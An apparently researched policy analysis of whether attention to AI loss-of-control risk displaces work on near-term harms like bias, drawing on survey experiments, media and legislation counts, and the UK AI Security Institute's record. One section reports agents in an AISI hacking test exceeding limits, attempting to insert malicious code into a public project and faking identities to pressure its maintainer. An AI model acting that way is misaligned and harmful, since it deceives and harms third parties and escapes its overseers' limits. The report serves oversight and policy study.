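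The existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk, raising its capability rating by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the same headlines' effects on ratings of immediate harms. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some will look significant by chance, so they also report P-values adjusted upwards.

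| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
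| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the distraction argument would lead us to expect, though only the first is clearly different from zero after adjustment. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second experiment, which was not quite statistically significant at the 0.05 level. The third experiment didn't reproduce it. Its result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely, at least among Americans. Nationality or noise might explain the difference, because half the participants in the second experiment were British and each participant rated only one randomly chosen immediate harm. The unweighted average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points out of ten, which would be small even if real.

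Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them, than existential ones. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

Hoes and Gilardi's article concludes that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than its title. In the University of Zurich's press summary, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, treating the study as showing that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human traits to AI, is closer to the evidence. It treats the result as evidence against distraction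 in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

The main reason for caution is that a participant can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas an institute has to divide limited staff time between them. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. And the article tests only whether headlines about existential risk reduce concern about immediate harms. The reverse effect matters just as much for a mixed mandate, and the same design could test it because some participants read about immediate harms.

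### A test that forces people to choose

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made respondents choose between messages about AI. The researchers want to build public pressure for AI regulation, and they tested which messages would move people to sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

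Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six themes.

Many people do worry about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say such scenarios concern them. That is close to the 57% in their own five-country survey who were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, but jobs did far better when people had to choose. The forced-choice scores are relative, so one theme can rise only if another falls. They therefore can't show whether hearing about extinction makes anyone less worried about jobs.

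The results suggest that if ministers respond to what moves voters, an institute will get more credit for work on employment or children than for work on loss of control. But messages about some other near-term harms, such as inequality and mental health, also did poorly, although one unpopular message lowered the mental health average. An institute that followed these scores might neglect both discrimination and loss of control.

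Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will also reduce catastrophic risk. A scandal over chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against larger dangers. They concede that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. The survey measured how persuasive the messages were and did not test whether the resulting pressure would reduce catastrophic risk.

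### An experiment with officials

Officials may also react differently from the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a March 2026 Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. The attendees had chosen to come, and there was no comparison group, so the figures are only suggestive. A survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also found no clear rise in concern. Participants became slightly more concerned after reading short texts on AI safety, but the change was too small to establish an effect.

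An institute's staff are more like these experts than like Prolific users, so a few headlines probably won't change what they believe. If a mixed mandate changes their priorities, it more likely does so through instructions, budgets and career prospects, which none of the experiments above varied.

A better experiment would recruit people whose jobs involve allocating money or staff, such as research funders, managers at regulators and staff at AI institutes. Each would get 100 staff-months to divide among projects that need 200 in total, including an audit of hiring software, a study of chatbots and depression, a test for self-replication and a test for deception. Some participants would first read a briefing about a loss-of-control incident, some a briefing about a discrimination scandal, and some a neutral text of the same length. If participants gave near-term projects an average of 45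 staff-months after the neutral text and 35 after the loss-of-control briefing, the briefing would have displaced 10 staff-months of near-term work. The discrimination briefing would test whether attention to near-term harms displaces work on loss of control.

That design measures the effect of alarm within a mixed mandate. To measure the effect of sharing a mandate, participants would have to play ministers with a larger budget that also pays for unrelated things, such as roads. Half would fund one body responsible for both categories and approve its spending plan. The other half would fund a separate body for each category. The difference in total near-term spending between the two groups would estimate the effect, which researchers can't do from real accounts.

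The practical obstacle is recruiting enough officials. If their allocations vary with a standard deviation of 20 staff-months, the experiment would need about 250 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 staff-months, and just over 60 in each group for a shift of 10. Few institutes employ that many people, so the researchers would need to recruit in several countries or have each official make several decisions. The choices would also need to have consequences. For instance, a foundation could promise to fund one participant's plan, picked at random.

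### Attention in the news, in law and in grants

Before these experiments, the evidence was mostly indirect. The 2023 analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cite in their critique of the distraction argument examined new policies, Google searches, grants and the Twitter followers of AI ethics advocates. It also drew a comparison with environmental campaigning. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk was associated with a fall of about 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright, but also with a rise of similar size in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. The League also received $1.33 million over three years from the Ford Foundation in August 2023, months after existential risk became front-page news.

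The analysis concluded that attention to existential risk had probably not reduced attention to current harms so far, though it found no single indicator conclusive. One indicator pointed the other way, since three of the four round tables on risks at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers had said in advance that other forums were better suited to current harms, so this may have been a division of labour. Still, a summit has a fixed number of sessions, so it resembles an institute's budget more closely than search traffic does.

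Existential risk receives a small share of AI coverage in newer counts of news articles. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts of AI from articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks made up about half of the coverage. Existential risks made up about 7%, less than legal, content-safety and cognitive risks and more than only environmental ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study of six countries by the same researchers, found that socioeconomic and environmental harms received the most coverage overall, but right-leaning American outlets focused most on malicious use.

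These figures make it hard to argue that extinction has come to dominate news coverage of AI. But both studies pool nearly three years of articles, so their overall percentages can't show whether coverage of bias fell when coverage of extinction rose. The studies are also becoming dated. In the six-country study, relatively few articles dealt with risks from how people interact with AI, a category that includes emotional dependence on chatbots. Later, in August 2025, Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time, according to Trippenbach and colleagues.

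*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent count of legislation. It covers 684 US federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, whose last major activity was between January 2020 and January 2026. A language model had classified each document by whether it mentioned a risk and whether it set out detailed measures against it.

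| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
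| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 |

The row closest to loss of control, AI pursuing its own goals, is near the bottom. The row on dangerous capabilities complicates the comparison, because its definition covers both models that spread copies of themselves and models that help people build weapons. If all of it counts as loss of control, the subject gets more mentions than discrimination. If none of it does, discrimination gets more than twice as many. (The study's appendix also prints the definitions of fraud and of cyberattacks under each other's headings, so those two rows need some caution.)

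A low count doesn't always mean weak protection. Hung and colleagues left out general laws that don't mention AI, and ordinary civil rights law already applies to much discrimination by software. They also gave a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order. Like the news studies, their study pools several years, so it shows how attention was divided but not whether one topic displaced another. Researchers could use the underlying records to test for displacement by checking whether documents that discuss AI pursuing its own goals are less likely to mention discrimination than others of similar length from the same year.

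Grant data would be more informative than counts of mentions, but the 2023 figures covered only two foundations and a few recipients, all on the AI ethics side. Measuring crowding out would require records from funders that support both kinds of work, including rejected applications.

### Two research communities

A body with plenty of money for both categories still has to find people to do the work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of the matching papers and remove those mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

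Roytburg and Miller scored each remaining paper by dividing its safety keywords by all its matching keywords. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. They called a paper "pure" safety if it scored 1, "pure" ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it fell in between. This produced 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They scored authors the same way and built a network of the 4,564 who had at least two papers.

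Their headline result is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. With two groups of roughly equal size, random pairing would give about 50%, so the split is real. How deep it goes is less certain, because of the way the study treats people in the middle. It reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. For every link between the communities, there are therefore 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. The share of links within a community is then

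(2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This matches the headline figure exactly, so the calculation has only two groups. Yet 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. The calculation must either leave them out or assign each of them to one group, and they are the people a body with a mixed mandate would most like to find. The "mixed" label is broad, though, since an author needs only one keyword from the other list to qualify.

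The keywords define safety and ethics communities that correspond only loosely to loss of control and near-term harms. The safety list includes "jailbreaking", "explainability" and even "testing", while the ethics list includes "deepfakes", "copyright" and "meaningful human control". A paper on stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous advice to teenagers could count as safety, and one on keeping humans in charge of autonomous weapons could count as ethics.

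Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The search found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false-positive rates were 41% and 56%, so they added the language model. Two human checkers agreed with the model on 109 and 113 of 120 decisions. This is good evidence that the papers belong in the study, but weaker evidence that each one is correctly classified as safety or ethics, because the score still depends on counting keywords.

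The study's best-known claim is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the links between the communities, but its detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people who connect researchers across the whole network, and very little of it is specific to the gap between safety and ethics.

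Distances in the network are similarly ambiguous. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels, so there is some separation. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. The study also does not compare the split with that between other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and speech recognition, where most people probably also write with close colleagues.

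### Recruiting from both communities

A body that needs both kinds of expert risks hiring mostly one kind if it recruits through acquaintances. If the first ten hires come from one community and recommend people they have worked with, most of the next ten will probably come from that community too. Advertising at both sets of conferences and putting people from both communities on hiring panels would help. Waiting for candidates who already work in both fields would be slow, although the number of mixed authors suggests such candidates are less rare than the headline figure implies.

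Specialists can also learn to work together after they arrive. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that require a model both to resist jailbreaking (attempts to get around its safeguards) and to treat different groups fairly. They also suggest that bias audits use safety researchers' methods for examining a model's inner workings. Projects like these would create some of the complementarity that optimists about mixed mandates assume.

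In the multitask model, specialisation makes the two categories compete less for staff time, because a fairness researcher who can't run a self-replication test won't be diverted to one, however urgent it is. The competition moves to vacancies, since each new post can go to only one specialist. Crowding out would then appear in job advertisements well before it appeared in published evaluations. It would also take longer to reverse, because a manager can reassign an engineer in a day but may need a year to build a team.

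Conference papers also show only some of the available experts. Psychiatrists, fraud investigators and discrimination lawyers seldom publish at machine-learning conferences, and some safety research appears only in company reports or preprints, which the study excludes. A near-term team drawn entirely from the ethics side of the network could still lack the expertise to study depression or bank fraud.

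A government could probably add loss of control to an institute's work without making voters care less about fraud or bias. Staffing both programmes would probably be harder, because researchers in each community mostly collaborate with each other. None of these counts shows that one community has grown at the other's expense. Showing that would require records of researchers changing fields and of the posts employers created, filled or cancelled.

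## The record of government AI safety institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with a mandate covering both discrimination and loss of control. In February 2025 the government renamed it and announced that it would not focus on bias. If work on loss of control crowds out work on near-term harms when one body handles both, AISI is one of the most likely places to see it happen.

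### The UK institute's first mandate

The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, has a box headed "Evaluation priorities" that lists four areas for early testing:

- Dual-use capabilities, such as helping people commit cybercrime, run disinformation campaigns or acquire weapons.
- Societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination.
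- System safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards hold up against people determined to break them.
- Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt when people try to intervene.

The government didn't rank these areas or assign any of them a share of the budget, but it did limit the institute's role. AISI would concentrate on the most advanced systems, so it never had the job of auditing the simpler software behind many complaints of discrimination. It would also avoid duplicating other organisations' work and have no say over whether companies released their models. For societal impacts, the government planned to build on the work of existing groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London.

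Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, described the remit just as broadly. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes his promise that AISI would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

### Early work on bias

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes two bias studies from its first months, when it had about two dozen researchers. In one, staff repeated an earlier experiment on image generators with newer models. These models produced better pictures but still showed stereotypes, and a request for "a poor white person" still sometimes produced mostly non-white faces.

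The other was a new test of career advice. AISI staff invented teenagers with different interests and personalities, varied their sex or their parents' jobs, and had a language model advise them in the role of a friend. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. AISI chose careers because biased advice could measurably affect earnings. The percentages come from a single example, and AISI presented the work at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit as a demonstration, not as robust research.

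AISI relied on three outside groups, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, for its loss-of-control demonstrations at the same summit. So at the start it designed its own bias tests but got much of its loss-of-control research from others, the opposite of what would be expected if loss-of-control work had simply crowded out work on near-term harms.

By February 2024, however, AISI planned to concentrate its societal work on psychological effects and on how AI changes what people believe. Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was leading that work. A team under a neuroscientist is better placed to study persuasion than hiring discrimination, and Biber's research on US agencies suggests that professional background often shapes what an agency does. Summerfield's background may therefore have led AISI to replace its work on bias with work on another near-term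 harm. The summary on AISI's *Blog* of the next published round of tests, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and safeguards, but did not mention societal impacts.

AISI returned to wider social effects in October 2024 with grants of up to £200,000 for "systemic AI safety". AISI defined this as the study of risks that arise when people deploy AI across society, beyond what tests of a single model can find. It invited proposals on misinformation, changes in the labour market, the protection of critical infrastructure, and what might go wrong in schools, hospitals and banks. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) adds that AISI had sought applications on bias in transport and emergency services. AISI announced 20 awards in April 2025, two months after it was renamed.

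### What the minister said had always been true

Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the AI Safety Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the team's work didn't centre on free speech or deciding what counts as bias. A spokesperson for his department went further in UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*, claiming that neither subject had ever been a priority.

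The spokesperson was wrong about the mandate. The founding paper listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination under "Evaluation priorities", and AISI showed its own bias test at the summit where ministers launched it. Kyle's wording is easier to defend, because AISI could list bias as a priority without centring its work on it. None of the 27 blog posts AISI published between its launch and its renaming has bias or discrimination in its title or summary. The career-advice test appears partway through a post on AISI's general approach.

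The disclaimer about free speech is stranger, since free speech wasn't one of the four evaluation areas. Ruling out work that AISI had never planned would save no staff time, so the disclaimer makes more sense as a message to people who associated "AI safety" with censorship.

Kyle kept loss of control in the institute's remit. He cited the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* on the possible dangers from models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and he called AISI critical to understanding those dangers. His statement and AISI's later work show that Meyer was mistaken to write, when the news broke, that the renamed institute no longer appeared to be working on the danger of AI "running amok".

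Kyle added a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. These are near-term harms as well as malicious use, so AISI gained staff for some near-term harms just as it formally gave up another.

### The objections and the government's reply

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. He said it was unclear whether anyone still planned to address them.

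Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact objected to the idea that security competes with transparency, because he thinks public confidence depends on both. He also warned that if the government stopped examining the data that companies use to train their models, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms. AISI had no power over training data even under its old name, so the public stood to lose knowledge about the models rather than control over them.

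The government answered that other teams handle bias. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, that his department was dealing with it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge supports technical and social remedies for discrimination, and AI assurance refers to ways of checking that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly.

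The problem with this division of labour is that the other teams don't seem able to do what AISI does. AISI tests leading companies' models before release, and Kyle gave no sign that the fairness programme had similar access. A grant for fairer hiring software also wouldn't help ministers find out whether a chatbot due out next month gives poorer teenagers worse advice. Ministers couldn't count on regulators to fill the gap either, because the Joint Committee on Human Rights found a lack of coordination.

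Kyle's reply that his department addresses these issues has since become harder to check, because Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department in July 2026. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that AISI would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, while other units would go to the business and culture departments. Its account of the ministers' answers doesn't mention the bias programmes. They may well have survived, but Kyle's reply no longer identifies who is responsible.

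Another limit is that AISI could not have blocked the release of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, under either of its names. In a parliamentary exchange on Westminster Brief, the minister pointed to regulations that apply when people use AI systems and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots. The MP Anneliese Dodds then noted that AISI's pre-release testing had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. A wider research mandate would have helped only if xAI or a regulator had acted on the results.

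### The 2025 research agenda

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, replaces the four evaluation areas with six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Loss of control falls mainly under autonomous systems, for which AISI had built 50 tasks to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI also planned to test whether models hide their abilities during evaluations or act against the people overseeing them.

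Near-term harms are mostly under societal resilience and human influence. Comparing these two domains with the founding paper's list shows which societal subjects survived.

| Societal subject in the 2023 founding paper | Place in the two societal domains in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Manipulation and persuasion | A central subject |
| Psychological effects | Attachment to chatbots and effects of their advice on wellbeing |
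| Democracy and trust in institutions | Large-scale manipulation and floods of AI-generated content |
| Privacy | Only personal information that a manipulative system might extract |
| Biased outputs | None |
| Systemic discrimination | None |

AISI also added subjects, including overreliance on AI, unstable markets and disruption to jobs. It described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. AISI therefore narrowed its scope only on bias and discrimination, and it expanded part of its near-term programme just afterwards.

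AISI said that in choosing research it considered whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes the risk much worse, and whether a government research body is best placed to work on solutions. A biased hiring program would do badly on these criteria because each rejected applicant suffers a limited harm, older software can discriminate too, and equality law already applies. The criteria might have excluded much of the work on bias even if Kyle had never mentioned it.

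AISI's criteria don't clearly exclude bias in frontier models. A model that gives worse advice to poorer people could affect millions of users, and few bodies outside the companies can test it before release. Fraud is also an old problem with its own police and regulators, yet AISI studies it. The criteria alone can't explain the decision to study fraud but not bias.

AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, a July 2025 description of its new Societal Resilience team, gives four starting priorities: critical overreliance, emotional dependence, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system. The team looks for serious harms that it can feasibly track and mitigate and that come from current or near-term systems. The document also mentions chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm. The programme is fairly broad and includes harms to everyday users, whom some worried a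 security institute would ignore.

### What AISI has published

AISI labels its blog posts by team, which allows a rough before-and-after count. The table runs from the launch to 20 April 2026.

| Team label | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation (announcements, grants, partnerships) | 19 | 14 |
| Red Team (attacks on models and safeguards) | 1 | 7 |
| Science of Evaluations | 2 | 6 |
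| Cyber and Autonomous Systems | 1 | 5 |
| Control (limiting what untrustworthy AI can do) | 0 | 4 |
| Societal Resilience | 0 | 4 |
| Engineering | 0 | 3 |
| Human Influence | 1 | 2 |
| Safety Cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) | 3 | 0 |
| Other teams | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 48 |

The two societal teams' share of posts rose from 1 of 27 (about 4%) to 6 of 48 (12.5%). Without the "Organisation" posts, it rose from 1 of 8 to 6 of 34. The early numbers are too small to prove that societal work grew, but the counts don't support the claim that AISI abandoned it. No title or summary in either column mentions bias or discrimination.

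The labels also make some of the work hard to see. "Cyber and Autonomous Systems" covers both malicious hacking and self-replication, and a post on child sexual abuse material appears under "Organisation". By subject, about ten of the 48 later posts are mainly on loss of control and about eight are mainly on near-term harms. Three of those eight deal with fraud, other crime or child sexual abuse material. Counting them as malicious use instead would change the ratio of loss-of-control posts to near-term-harm posts from nearly equal to about two to one.

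From 21 April to 26 October 2026, AISI published another 27 posts. Only two are mainly about effects on users: one on sycophancy and one on whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Most of the others are about cyber tests, agents, evaluation methods and partnerships.

The count also understates AISI's slower research with human participants. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen describes her AISI team's studies, which had nearly 100,000 participants in total. In the studies that followed people over time, users sought more AI companionship but enjoyed it less, and emotional conversations with AI brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

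AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its main public summary of its results, still covered both loss of control and societal impacts in December 2025, with a chapter on each. Models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though AISI had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The societal findings include growing use of AI to research political issues and more persuasive models.

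### Money and posts

The grant figures look less balanced. The 20 systemic safety projects could receive up to £200,000 each, or £4 million in total. By February 2026 the Alignment Project, AISI's fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend, had £27 million, nearly seven times as much, and had chosen its first 60 projects. Most of this research bears on loss of control.

Partners contributed to the £27 million, and AISI also pays for societal research through a separate Challenge Fund, so the gap doesn't show how AISI divides its own money. Outside donors may have been more willing to pay for alignment. If so, loss-of-control work brought in money that an institute covering only near-term harms would never have received, rather than taking money from research on bias.

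AISI's total funding is rising. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) reports £120 million for AISI in the government's October 2026 plans, alongside £165 million for biosecurity. *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) presents keeping the UK safe from threats as one aim of the package. Neither the £120 million nor AISI's early headcount (two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by May) is broken down by team, so these figures can't show whether near-term work is gaining or losing resources.

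A more recent AISI job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, which closed to applicants in June 2026, was for a post on the Societal Impacts team. The team studies AI-enabled crime, loss of trust in information, harm to psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information), but the advertisement doesn't list discrimination. The required skills include writing Python code and understanding recent machine-learning research, while training in a field such as economics or criminology is only desirable. These requirements are normal for an engineering post, but a team that hired mainly in this way would find it hard to take up discrimination again, even if ministers changed their minds.

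### The agent incidents of summer 2026

In late July 2026 an incident occurred at AISI itself. Its *Incident Report* explains that staff were comparing two simulated computer networks by setting AI agents a hacking challenge. They ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access and with some of the developers' safety filters switched off. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

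Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but described the episode as the clearest real-world example it had seen of risks from autonomy and deception that no one had specifically prompted.

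These percentages don't apply to ordinary use. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a badly configured task led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by exceeding the intended limits. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly. AISI was also unsure when the agents recognised that they were acting on real people.

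Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the security alert. AISI then promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also began searching past tests for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR. Its later posts include a study of why Mythos 5 acted as it did and a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

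A test for malicious use had produced some of AISI's best evidence about loss of control, a strong example of how work on one risk can help with another. Research on manipulation was also relevant, because the agent's main method was to deceive a person. Bias research would have contributed little. Work on security and work on loss of control share staff, simulated networks and access to models. Discrimination research uses the same access but needs different tests and expertise.

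### The US institute and its successor

The US Department of Commerce announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023. Its plans included technical guidance on identifying and reducing harmful algorithmic discrimination. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

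Discrimination and loss of control were both missing from that list. Loss of control may have been left out because most of the evidence for it in 2025 came from artificial experiments, so it didn't count as "demonstrable." That doesn't explain the omission of discrimination, which researchers can demonstrate with a test as simple as AISI's career-advice study. After AISI's agents targeted real people in July 2026, CAISI could reasonably treat some loss-of-control risks as demonstrable under its existing instructions.

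CAISI's recent work with its British counterpart has focused on security. In July 2026 the two bodies published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's cyber capabilities, which found that it trailed the leading closed American models. One joint project doesn't show everything CAISI does, but this one fits Lutnick's instructions.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as director, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, in temporary charge. A month earlier, the House science committee had advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026). If passed, the law would make it harder for a later secretary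 to abolish or remake the centre by announcement, but it could also make a narrow mandate last longer.

### Other countries' institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies that worked on the safety of advanced AI, relied heavily on evaluations and had no regulatory powers. Critics already thought the institutes specialised too much in one part of AI safety. The study recommended publishing an order of priorities, which would have helped because outsiders could then see when a subject moved down the list. AISI's 2025 agenda numbers six domains and gives criteria for choosing them, but doesn't present the numbers as a ranking.

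Japan's institute started with a different set of subjects. Its 2024 *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* covers ten, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness and inclusion, privacy, security and robustness, but not loss of control. The guide is for people who develop or provide AI systems, who are more likely to face a product that is unfair or leaks data than one that escapes human control, so it may not reflect the institute's whole research programme.

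Singapore's institute has also worked on ordinary product failures. In a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which AISI described in July 2025, Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. This let each institute specialise while the exercise still covered both subjects.

Unlike the safety institutes, the EU's AI Office helps enforce a law, the AI Act. Recital 110 of the Act covers both discrimination and loss of control. Renaming the office wouldn't remove either risk from the recital, though officials could still neglect either.

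The official documents contain every combination of the two subjects:

| Document | Discrimination or fairness | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| UK founding paper, 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| UK research agenda, 2025 | No | Yes |
| US renaming statement, 2025 | No | No |
| Japanese evaluation guide, 2024 | Yes | No |
| EU *Recital 110* | Yes | Yes |

The US centre named neither discrimination nor loss of control among its risks. If work on loss of control were the main reason for dropping discrimination, the US centre should have been the most likely to keep it. Five documents with different purposes can't settle the matter, but they make it look unlikely that work on loss of control crowds out work on near-term harms as a rule.

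By 2026 these bodies were cooperating mainly on methods. Japan, Singapore, Canada, the EU and the US are among the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AISI, 2026), which was founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, members discussed how to test agents, and the network completed its first guidance on good practice. Governments that disagree about which harms matter can still agree on how to run a sound test, and a country can choose to apply the shared methods to discrimination. But because the Seoul meeting dealt with agents, methods for testing them will probably mature first.

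### Crowding out, politics or security

Concern about loss of control is one possible reason for these changes. Politicians might also have removed bias from the institutes' work because they disliked the subject, or a turn towards national security might have reduced attention to both near-term harms and loss of control. Each explanation fits some of the changes better than others.

Bias faded from AISI's published work during 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office and before Kyle renamed the institute, which counts against American pressure as the original cause. Tests of agents may have crowded out work on bias, since AISI was small and was expanding those tests. But AISI's plan in February 2024 was to move from bias to psychological effects, so the published evidence points at least as strongly to bias being displaced by other near-term work.

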